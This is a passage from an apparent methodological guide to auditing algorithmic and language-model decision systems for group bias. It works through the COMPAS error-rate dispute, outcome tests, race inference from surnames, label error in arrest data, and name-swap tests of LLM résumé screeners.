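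Correcting for multiple tests made a large difference. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants and 6.1% on Hispanic applicants. After correction, the figure for Hispanic applicants is close to zero, so the evidence of a widespread problem for them is weak. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a regulator investigating a single employer might still care about the uncorrected result.

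The games contain no obvious information about race, and pymetrics had tried to remove bias from its models. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and found that training constrained the models to avoid adverse impact. The constraint may have failed elsewhere because the applicants for a position differed from the people on whom the company had tested its model. Training on current employees may also have carried over the effects of earlier hiring. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed each model, so they cannot separate these causes or say whether a less discriminatory model was available.

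About 60% of applicants did not give their race. The study probably undercounts the people affected, since it leaves out these applicants and positions where too few people answered. But the percentages could be too high or too low if people who withheld their race fared differently from those who gave it. The study also had no measure of who would have done the job well and no record of how each employer used the recommendations. It covers only one vendor, whose games may produce different results from software that reads résumés.

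Comparing groups also misses individuals whom a vendor's models reject for every position they apply for. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position independently rejected people at the average rate of 41.8%, only about 3% would be rejected from all four. Some models served more than one company, and an applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so one poor performance could count repeatedly.

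For comparison, the researchers examined an earlier experiment with about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if each company decided independently. The comparison is limited because the experimenters had made the fictional applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers deciding independently would reject some of them repeatedly.

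The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, so none was rejected by all of them. When the researchers simulated a more realistic range of applications, people had to apply to 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. They would have needed to apply to only 10 if the decisions had been independent.

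### Why equal error rates and equal predictive value conflict

Selection rates do not show whether the decisions were right. If an organisation has recorded outcomes, the auditor can also compare errors, but reasonable ways of comparing them can give opposite answers. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending.

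In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. The journalists counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk. In the table, the *base rate* is the share of a group that had the outcome, here a new arrest. The *positive predictive value* is the share of people flagged as higher risk who had the outcome.

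| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised that Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have been flagged as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score meant much the same for both groups because its predictive values were similar. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) also rejected the charge of bias, which they attributed to faulty statistics.

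The two sides were reading different rows of the same table. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the rows constrain each other:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value] × (1 − false negative rate)

The formula follows from counting people. The base rate and the false negative rate determine how many people the system flags correctly. Given that number, the predictive value determines how many it flags wrongly. Dividing the number flagged wrongly by the number of people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

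Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, and the system has a predictive value of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

In this example, an innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged, even though both groups are treated the same. When base rates differ, a system with equal predictive values can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

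A developer can choose which measure to leave unequal. In the example, giving both groups a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30% produces predictive values of 78% for group A and 60% for group B, so flags in group B would be wrong much more often. Keeping the predictive values equal and equalising only the false positive rates can have even worse results. Chouldechova calculated that this would raise COMPAS's false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%.

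Some imbalance was mathematically unavoidable, but that does not make it harmless. If a flag adds six months of detention, Black defendants who would not have been rearrested would spend an average of 1.3 months longer in detention than White defendants who also would not have been rearrested (the gap in false positive rates, 21.4 percentage points, multiplied by six). Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

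The data in the dispute were also imperfect. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake with a cut-off date had left too many reoffenders in the dataset. Correcting it lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake affected the predictive values but hardly changed the error rates on which ProPublica based its case. Everyone in the dispute had to use arrests as a measure of crime.

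### Choosing a measure

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that the two sides were answering different questions. Predictive value concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while error rates concern what to do, because they show how often decisions based on the score will affect the wrong people. Hellman regards a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a warning that the data may be biased or that the system may be compounding an earlier injustice, but not as unfairness in itself. COMPAS made 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and about 0.8 among White defendants, so its mistakes tended to be harsh for Black defendants and lenient for White defendants.

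For an organisation, the choice should depend on what the decision does to people.

| Main concern | Measure to compare |
|---|---|
| Access to a job or service | Selection rate and impact ratio |
| Sparing people an undeserved penalty or investigation | False positive rate, where a positive leads to the penalty |
| Reaching everyone who needs help | False negative rate, where a positive leads to help |
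| Staff reading a score the same way for everyone | Calibration and predictive value |

A benefits office that freezes suspicious claims should give most weight to the share of honest claimants in each group whose claims it freezes. A hospital offering extra care should look first at the share of sick patients it misses in each group. If staff see the score and use their own judgement, calibration matters too, because a score of 7 will mislead them if it corresponds to different levels of risk in different groups.

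The organisation should choose its main measure before seeing the results and write down why. Otherwise it can pick whichever one makes the system look fair. It should still report the others, since a reader may reasonably care about a different kind of error. If two measures matter, the organisation can set a maximum difference between groups for each instead of requiring exact equality. Chouldechova found that letting the predictive values for COMPAS differ between groups by as little as five percentage points allowed a wide range of possible error rates.

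A system can equalise false negative rates without helping anyone, by missing more people in the group it used to serve well. The auditor should therefore check whether a gap closed because one group's results improved or because the other's got worse.

### When groups differ in risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to using error rates as a test of fairness at all. When risk is distributed differently in two groups, a system that estimates every individual's risk correctly and applies one threshold to everyone will usually produce different error rates for the two groups. In the invented housing example, the model was calibrated, but the false positive rates were 25% and 11% because group A contained more people at high risk.

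Some researchers argue that organisations should generally treat people with similar risks alike. Forcing error rates to match between groups can mean classifying low-risk people in one group as high-risk, or high-risk people in the other as low-risk. This may harm members of both groups.

This is a good reason not to treat every gap in error rates as discrimination. But this reasoning depends on the system estimating risk well, and Corbett-Davies and Goel explain how a bank could exploit that. Suppose half the applicants in a neighbourhood have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk, whatever their race. A bank that looks only at the neighbourhood gives everyone a score of 20% and refuses them all. The score is calibrated for both races, but if the neighbourhood is mostly Black, the bank has refused many creditworthy Black applicants by ignoring their incomes. An auditor who is told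 that a gap reflects real differences in risk should ask what information the model left out and whether its label is sound.

The same difficulty affects *outcome tests*, which compare success rates among the people selected. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its White borrowers, the bank may be holding Black applicants to a higher standard. However, the test compares average borrowers, while the bank's standard shows only in how it treats borderline applicants. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, give an example in which a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. One group repays 71% of the time and the other 64%, because the first has more applicants far above the threshold. This problem is called *infra-marginality*. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) examined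 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the problem produced misleading results in practice.

Gaebler and Goel propose combining the outcome test with a comparison of selection rates. If a group is selected less often but succeeds more often once selected, the combined test indicates that it is held to a higher standard. In the lending example, the group that repays more often also gets more loans, so the combined test correctly gives no evidence of discrimination.

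The test is provably right under one main condition: as the estimated chance of repayment rises, the share of applicants who belong to a given group must steadily rise or steadily fall. This condition can fail when one group's chances are much more spread out than the other's. In one example, the test wrongly reports discrimination by a bank that applies the same 50% threshold to everyone. The bank lends to 50% of one group and 38% of the other, with repayment rates of 62% and 67% respectively.

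The condition held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, reoffending and police searches, although the researchers had to estimate the risks from incomplete records. For searches, the warning sign is a group that officers search more often but find contraband on less often. The researchers then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies and found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people.

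This test needs only two numbers per group, so it is a useful addition to the impact ratio. It can't rule out bias when the two numbers disagree, and it still requires accurately recorded outcomes.

### When nobody recorded group membership

To make any of these comparisons, the auditor must know which group each person belongs to. The best source is usually the people themselves. An organisation can ask them after they apply, make answering voluntary, explain that the answers are used to check fairness, and keep the answers from anyone making the decision. In the pymetrics data, 52% of applicants did not give their gender and 60% did not give their race, partly because employers could choose whether to let the company ask.

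Some organisations can't ask people their race, or need to examine decisions they have already made. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) notes that missing race data makes it hard for lenders and regulators to audit loans other than mortgages. A common substitute for this data in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census data on surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. The tax study used a version that also uses first names.

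An auditor can use these probabilities to assign each person to the most likely group, or to any group whose probability passes a cut-off. Alternatively, the auditor can count each person partly in each group, in proportion to the probabilities, as in the tax study. Either method can give wrong results even when every probability is correct.

Suppose two areas each have 1,000 loan applicants. The first is 80% Black and 20% White, and the second is the reverse. The auditor knows only where applicants live. In one scenario, the bank approves 50% of applicants in the first area and 80% in the second, regardless of race. In the other, it approves 50% of Black applicants and 80% of White applicants, regardless of area.

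| What approval depends on | True gap between White and Black approval rates | Gap when each person is assigned to the likeliest group | Gap when people are weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area only | 18 points | 30 points | 18 points |
| Race only | 30 points | 18 points | 11 points |

When approval depends on area, assigning people to groups exaggerates the gap because it labels everyone in the low-approval area Black. When approval depends on race, both methods understate the gap because they mix Black and White applicants. The weighted method does worst when the bank treats Black and White neighbours differently, which is the case an auditor most wants to detect.

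Chen, Kallus and Mao (2018) found similar errors in *Fairness Under Unawareness* when they tested both methods on real mortgage applications for which race was known, using only location to estimate race. Assigning people by a cut-off generally overstated the gap, by an amount that varied greatly with the cut-off, while weighting tended to understate it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites earlier research in which estimates were also highly sensitive to the cut-off. Because there is no obvious right cut-off, an organisation could change how fair it appears by choosing a different one.

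*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proves that estimates weighted by race probabilities remain biased, even with unlimited data, if the errors in those probabilities are related to the outcome. The 2026 paper on *ℓBISG*, a method for predicting race from names, proves that assigning people to their likeliest group has the same weakness. With more data, the estimated outcome rate for Black people approaches the rate for people the method labels Black, which may differ from the rate for people who are Black.

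The 2023 paper offers a correction that uses surnames to separate the effects of race from those of location. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, in the same place and with the same other recorded characteristics. This is plausible for a model that never sees names, but doubtful for a recruiter who reads them and may react to the name itself.

An audit that relies on estimated probabilities of people's race should report a range for the gap between groups, because those estimates can be wrong. In *De-Biasing the Bias*, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) recalculate the differences in a model's performance under several assumed levels of error in the race probabilities, using a tool that guides osteoporosis treatment as their example. If the gap persists at every plausible level of error, the auditor can be fairly confident in it. If it vanishes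 under small errors, the organisation needs better data before drawing a conclusion.

Even a small survey can provide those data. An organisation can ask 1,000 past applicants for their race and compare the answers with the inferred probabilities, separately for accepted and rejected applicants. If the probabilities are accurate for one set and not the other, the errors are related to the decision and will distort the estimated gap. A survey is also the only practical option for characteristics such as disability, which a name and address do not reveal.

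## Testing a system when its recorded outcomes cannot be trusted

Error rates, predictive values and calibration all compare a system's predictions with recorded outcomes, so if the records are wrong more often for one group, these measures will be wrong too. An audit can then clear a biased system or find bias in a fair one.

### Arrests as a record of offending

Developers train and test COMPAS and similar tools on new arrests, because nobody can observe every crime. But an arrest also depends on whether anyone reported the crime, how hard the police looked for the offender and whether they found the right person.

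Arrests are a particularly poor record of drug crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that many tools still count drug arrests as reoffending.

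Some researchers prefer to test tools on arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines how accurately these arrests reflect offending. It uses about 3.5 million police reports from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender recorded as Black or White.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
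|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For every offence studied, police arrested a larger share of White offenders than of Black offenders, the opposite of the pattern for drug crimes. An auditor who assumes that arrest figures always overstate offending by Black people could therefore correct them in the wrong direction.

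Much of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Police in each area arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's cases with Black offenders and 5% of those with White offenders. A tool trained on statewide arrests would probably underestimate the risk of reoffending among people from Memphis.

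The police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help. The data cannot show which explanation is right. They also leave out crimes that the police never heard about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes.

### How label errors distort error rates

In an invented example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend. A system flags 280 of the reoffenders in each group. It also flags 60 of the 600 people in group A who do not reoffend and 120 of the 600 in group B, so the actual false positive rates are 10% for group A and 20% for group B.

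Police arrest every reoffender in group B but may miss some in group A. The records treat anyone without a new arrest as not having reoffended. If the system flags a reoffender whom the police missed, the correct flag looks like a false positive.

| Share of group A's reoffenders arrested | Recorded false positive rate, group A | Recorded false positive rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 20% |
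| 70% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 20% |

The recorded gap disappears when police miss 30% of group A's reoffenders and reverses when they miss half, even though the system still flags innocent people in group B twice as often as in group A. The recorded false negative rate stays at 30% for both groups only because the example assumes that police are equally likely to catch flagged and unflagged reoffenders.

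Label errors can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal amounts of crime but police patrol one more heavily. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows that adding a person's neighbourhood to a model can then improve its predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of crime.

Comparing people with similar criminal histories does not avoid the problem, because those histories consist of arrests too. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) examines the bias that arrest-based histories introduce when researchers compare risk scores by race.

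### Comparing scores with an independent outcome

A system can be tested against an outcome that another organisation recorded for a different purpose, because that outcome may not contain the same errors as the label. The study of the hospital cost model used laboratory results in this way.

*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) reports the hospital check of Allegheny County's child abuse screening tool mentioned earlier. The rate of hospital visits for injuries was 14.5 per 100 among the 5% of children with the highest scores and 4.9 per 100 among children with scores in the lower half.

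The researchers also looked at hospital visits for cancer, which abuse does not cause, and found no association with the scores. This makes it less likely that the tool was simply picking out families who use hospitals more. The scores were particularly sensitive to the risk facing White children, so the child protection system may be under-protecting these children.

Such a check requires permission to use another organisation's records and a reliable way to match people between the two sets of records. The independent outcome may also be rare. Even among the highest-scoring children, the rate of hospital visits for injuries from abuse was only 2 per 100, too low for precise comparisons between small groups. Hospital records also miss most neglect. If the authorities successfully protect high-scoring children, the lack of injuries can make accurate scores look wrong.

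### Having experts judge a sample again

If no independent record exists, experts can judge a sample of cases again without seeing the scores or the original decisions. The sample must include people the system passed over, because its false negatives are among them.

Suppose a system flags 200 people in a group as needing help and leaves 800 unflagged. Experts review 100 files from each set and find that 60 of the flagged people and 10 of the unflagged people needed help. Counting only the reviewed files gives a false negative rate of 10 out of 70, or 14%. But each reviewed file represents two flagged people or eight unflagged ones, so the auditor should estimate that 120 flagged and 80 unflagged people needed help. The estimated false negative rate is then 80 out of 200, or 40%.

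This estimate is imprecise, because a finding of 10 cases in 100 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Allowing for that error alone, the false negative rate could be between 22% and 51%. A larger sample would narrow the range, but experts' time is expensive. If two experts each spend half an hour on every file, 200 files take 200 hours of their combined time, and the auditor needs a separate sample for each group.

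Chew and colleagues distinguish errors of habit from errors of tiredness. It helps to separate the two if several experts judge the same file and each expert judges some files twice. Even experts who agree may share a bias, and they cannot recover facts that nobody recorded. Although experts can grade an essay again, they cannot tell from a court file whether someone committed an undetected crime.

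### Acting on a random sample

An organisation can accept a random sample of applicants, whatever their scores, to record outcomes for people it would normally turn away. The IRS similarly audits some tax returns at random.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo accepted in the usual way. The random sample therefore produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have.

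In return, the random sample let the researchers check their other tests. When they tested a model only on accepted applicants, their estimate of its AUC was typically off by about 0.12. Estimating the rejected applicants' missing outcomes from the model's scores reduced the error to about 0.01. A random sample can therefore show whether a cheaper method is good enough for later audits. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so this estimation method may work less well elsewhere. In simulations, its estimates became less accurate when staff overrode decisions using information the model lacked. The study also did not compare groups of borrowers, which would require a larger sample.

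Random decisions can harm the people they are meant to help, since a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one who never got the loan. Few people would accept a court detaining defendants at random. An organisation can limit the harm by randomising only borderline cases, but the results apply only to people near the threshold. Randomising also fills in missing outcomes without correcting wrong ones, so a court that released everyone would still have records of arrests rather than crimes.

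### Finding how much label error would overturn the result

An auditor who can't collect more accurate outcome data can still use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how wrong the recorded outcomes would have to be to change the audit's conclusion.

In the last row of the invented example, the records show a false positive rate of 25% for group A (200 of the 800 people without a new arrest) and 20% for group B. Some of those 800 may be hidden reoffenders, people who committed another crime without being caught. The true rate for group A must lie between two limits:

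lowest rate = (flagged people without an arrest − hidden reoffenders) ÷ (all people without an arrest − hidden reoffenders)

highest rate = flagged people without an arrest ÷ (all people without an arrest − hidden reoffenders)

The rate is lowest if the system flagged every hidden reoffender and highest if it flagged none. With 50 hidden reoffenders, the limits are 150 ÷ 750 = 20% and 200 ÷ 750 = 27%. Closing the gap would therefore take at least 50 hidden reoffenders, a fifth of all reoffenders in group A. If the system flagged 70% of hidden reoffenders, as it did with recorded ones, closing the gap would take 80 hidden reoffenders.

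In their 2020 paper, Fogliato and colleagues applied this method to COMPAS. They assumed that the records were complete for Black defendants, but that another 12% of White defendants had reoffended without being arrested. This would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. Under most assumptions about which White defendants had reoffended, the disparities in error rates became larger, even though unequal reoffending rates could no longer explain them.

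The evidence that COMPAS was calibrated by race was also fragile. COMPAS would fail a standard test if 20 White reoffenders had gone undetected and all had a score of 8, or if 30 had gone undetected and were spread more evenly over several scores. The researchers also built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data that appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders, but that apparent bias could disappear if police had missed 6.9% of White reoffenders.

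The auditor still has to decide how much label error is plausible. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates a gap of 12.42% to 19.01% between the recorded reoffending rates of otherwise similar Black and White people in the COMPAS data. It treats this gap as strong but not conclusive evidence of bias in arrests. The people compared may differ in ways the data do not show, and the violent crime figures suggest that errors in arrests can also run in the other direction.

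Sensitivity analysis takes little effort, but the result may be too vague to use. With 12% hidden reoffenders, the AUC of COMPAS for White defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) finds that realistic errors in the data often make the range for a fairness measure too wide to be informative. In that case, the organisation needs more reliable outcome data before it can claim that its system passed or failed.

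### Testing whether a score predicts something it should not

Coston's test of discriminant validity, mentioned earlier in connection with fraud and honest mistakes, asks a narrower question that does not require the true outcome. It checks whether a score predicts reasonable stand-ins for the intended outcome better than it predicts something it should not be measuring. For a law school that wants to admit students who will do well, the steps are:

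1. **Choose the outcomes.** The *permissible proxies* might be first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam, which lawyers must take to practise. The *impermissible proxy* might be race or gender.
2. **Calibrate the score to each outcome.** Use part of the data to turn the score into a probability of good grades, a probability of passing the bar exam, and so on.
3. **Calculate the losses.** On separate data, measure how far each probability was from what happened. With squared error, a student who had a 60% chance of good grades and got them has a loss of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.
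4. **Rank the losses.** For each person, give the best-predicted outcome a rank of 1 and the worst a rank of 4. Then calculate the average rank of the impermissible proxy.
5. **Test the average.** Shuffle each person's losses among the four outcomes many times. The score passes if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give the impermissible proxy an average rank as high as the real one.

With only one permissible proxy, the auditor skips the ranking of outcomes and tests the difference between each person's two losses.

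The null hypothesis is that the score predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as the permissible ones. A score passes only if the data give strong evidence against this. The test limits the chance of wrongly passing a score to 5%, but sets no limit on the chance of wrongly failing one. A failure may mean that the score tracks race, or that the sample was too small to show otherwise. Coston recommends repeating a failed test on more data, then reconsidering the label and the purpose of the model if the score fails again.

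### Why the law-school models failed for race

Coston trained three models to predict first-year grades from admission test scores and undergraduate grades. One was an ordinary model, and the other two used *adversarial training*, which trains a second model to predict a student's race or gender from the first model's internal data, and trains the first to prevent this.

The ordinary model passed the test for gender but not for race. Training a model to hide gender or race did not change the result for that attribute. In the ordinary model, race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people, and gender for only 2.4%.

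These results may reflect the dataset more than the models, because the dataset codes 93% of people as White. A model with no information about individuals can give everyone a 93% chance of being White and have a very small loss for most of them. Only about half of people have above-median grades, so the same approach produces much larger losses there. Coston intended the calibration step to stop such differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't appear to do so fully.

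Another of Coston's results supports this explanation. The ordinary model also failed when the impermissible proxy was high family income, which about 8% of applicants had. Its AUC for income was only 0.54, little better than guessing, yet after calibration its loss for 92% of people was smaller when predicting income than when predicting grades.

The AUC for race gives clearer evidence, since always guessing the larger group does not raise it. It was 0.89 for the ordinary model, so that model's scores contained a lot of information about race. Adversarial training reduced it to 0.64, a substantial improvement that the pass-or-fail result did not show. An auditor can check for the base-rate problem by running the pass-or-fail test on a score that is identical for everyone. If that score also fails, a model's failure is weak evidence about that model.

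### What the test cannot establish about COMPAS

Coston also tested COMPAS, using a new arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. The impermissible proxies were being under 25 and being Black. Age matters because a court may learn little from a score that mostly identifies young defendants.

COMPAS failed the test for age. Its scores predicted whether a defendant was under 25 (AUC 0.69) almost as well as they predicted new arrests (AUC 0.70). A model that Coston trained on defendants' records also failed, so the problem is not specific to COMPAS. But people under 25 are a minority of defendants, and this base rate may have contributed to both failures.

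The p-value for race was 0.0255. This would have passed if it were the only test, but Coston had run two and therefore required the smaller of the two p-values to be no more than 0.025. A miss this narrow is weak evidence either way, so an auditor should report the p-value along with the verdict.

The data covered only defendants who could have reoffended, so the results may not apply to defendants whom courts detained. A more basic limit is that the test does not check whether the permissible proxy is itself sound. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would pass the test for race even if arrests were a poor measure of who had committed crimes.

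## Testing language models that screen, score or advise

Some organisations give job applications or patient notes to a general *language model* instead of training a model on their own records. A language model is one that a developer has trained on huge amounts of text to respond to instructions. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many small companies and government agencies use such models without adapting them, although reliable figures do not exist.

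Auditors usually cannot inspect these models' training data. A written instruction, called a *prompt*, also partly replaces the label and the objective. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, for example, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. The prompt did not define a good candidate, so each model had to supply its own standard.

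Criteria such as "strong fit" cause the same problem. The auditor should ask the hiring manager what evidence would show a strong fit, rewrite the prompt as a list of that evidence, and run both versions on the same applications. If the ranking changes a lot, the original wording left an important choice to the model.

The auditor should also record the exact model, prompt and settings, because results for one model may not hold for another. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave the same medical cases to 17 models in 24 configurations. The share of responses that gave a White male patient the higher dose of an opioid painkiller ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

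### Whether the model recognises the better candidate

Before looking for bias, the auditor should check that the model can perform its task. Castleman and colleagues built such a test from 186 job advertisements. They had language models write a résumé that met a job's requirements, then made stronger or weaker versions by adding or removing one to three qualifications. They therefore knew which candidate in each pair was better without relying on past hiring decisions.

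When two candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified candidate in 87% to 93% of pairs, GPT-5 in 83% to 90%, and GPT-4o-mini in 50% to 59%, depending on which model had written the résumés. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 chose correctly at least 98% of the time. Most models' errors were failures to choose either candidate, which a person could still correct. Accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on average with real résumés from an online forum.

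The models did slightly worse when candidates differed in soft skills such as "passion" (81% correct) than when they differed in educational credentials (85%). This is another reason to avoid vague criteria.

### Running a paired test

A *paired test* gives a system two versions of the same case that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. Economists developed the method to test employers. In a 2004 experiment that Gao and colleagues describe, applications with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names.

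To run the test on a language model:

1. Take a few hundred real cases and remove the identifying details. Keep the prompt, output format and settings that staff use.
2. Make versions of each case that differ only in the name or another signal, such as a pronoun or a club. Use many names for each group, and give every group the same cases.
3. Add controls. Include some pairs in which one candidate is clearly better, and give one group a small artificial disadvantage in others to see whether the test detects it.
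4. Run each version several times, and shuffle the order if the system ranks a list.
5. Compare both scores and decisions within each pair, then correct for the number of comparisons.
6. Repeat the test with other prompts that staff might plausibly use.

For yes-or-no decisions, only the pairs with different answers reveal a gap. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of applications. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points. *McNemar's test* checks whether chance could explain such a split:

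χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is a very unlikely explanation here.

Repeated runs matter because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. Young and Matthews cite research in which a clinical system chose a different action in 8.7% of repeats of an identical request, rising to 17.9% for decisions about controlled drugs. So if changing a patient's name alters 9% of answers, the name may have had no effect.

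The auditor should still check the direction of the changes. Suppose that running the same 1,000 cases again without edits changes 90 decisions, 45 in each direction. Changing the names also changes 90 decisions, but 70 of those changes favour one group and 20 favour the other. The share of changed decisions is the same in both tests, but changing the names produces a gap of 5 percentage points between the groups' rates of favourable decisions.

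Even careful researchers can fail to give every group the same cases. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) ran a side test of different wordings and at first found that Black applicants were rated 0.32 points lower. The Black names had happened to appear on weaker applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when they compared ratings of the same applications.

### What a name signals

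*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a name can suggest a person's education, income and citizenship as well as their race and sex. A title such as "Mrs" also reveals marital status. If a test uses only one name for each group, the auditor cannot tell whether the model is reacting to the group or to that particular name. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each of six ethnic groups.

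Some signals of race or ethnicity are too weak for a model to detect. When Keita and colleagues showed four models full applications, including clubs and languages, the models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants as intended in at least 98.5% of answers. The rates were only 48% for Native American applicants and 8% for White applicants, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell. Before relying on a result that shows no gap, an auditor can ask the model in a separate session to identify each applicant's group.

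According to *Beyond the Name* (2026), models can recover an applicant's ethnic and cultural background from résumés even after names are removed. A paired test would still be needed to show whether that background affects the models' decisions.

### What recent tests have found

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The table shows six of them. The figures are in percentage points, and a positive figure means that the model accepted more White-named or male candidates.

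| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.4 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model to favour White names or men. Its racial gap was larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among human recruiters. The 13 later models either favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, or showed no clear racial gap. The researchers suggest that developers' attempts to remove bias went too far and have since improved. But GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023, so the results cannot show that older models in general favoured White names.

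Vohra and Ravikiran tested five mostly newer models, three commercial (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). They made 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. Black job applicants scored 0.05 points higher than White applicants on a scale of 1 to 5, and the two groups' shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

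They also checked how small a gap their test could detect. The test measured an artificial gap of 0.5 positions in the rankings of emergency patients as 0.48, but it could not reliably detect gaps of 0.1 or less. The results are therefore good evidence against large gaps in these models under these prompts. Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race, so an employer who ranks candidates this way should shuffle the list.

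*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found 29 significant differences between groups of names in Nemotron-3-Ultra's results, but none in those of MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B. According to the paper, finding no significant difference does not make a model neutral.

Which group a model favours can also depend on what it is asked to produce. Keita and colleagues asked five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model's average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions, whereas most of the models Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews.

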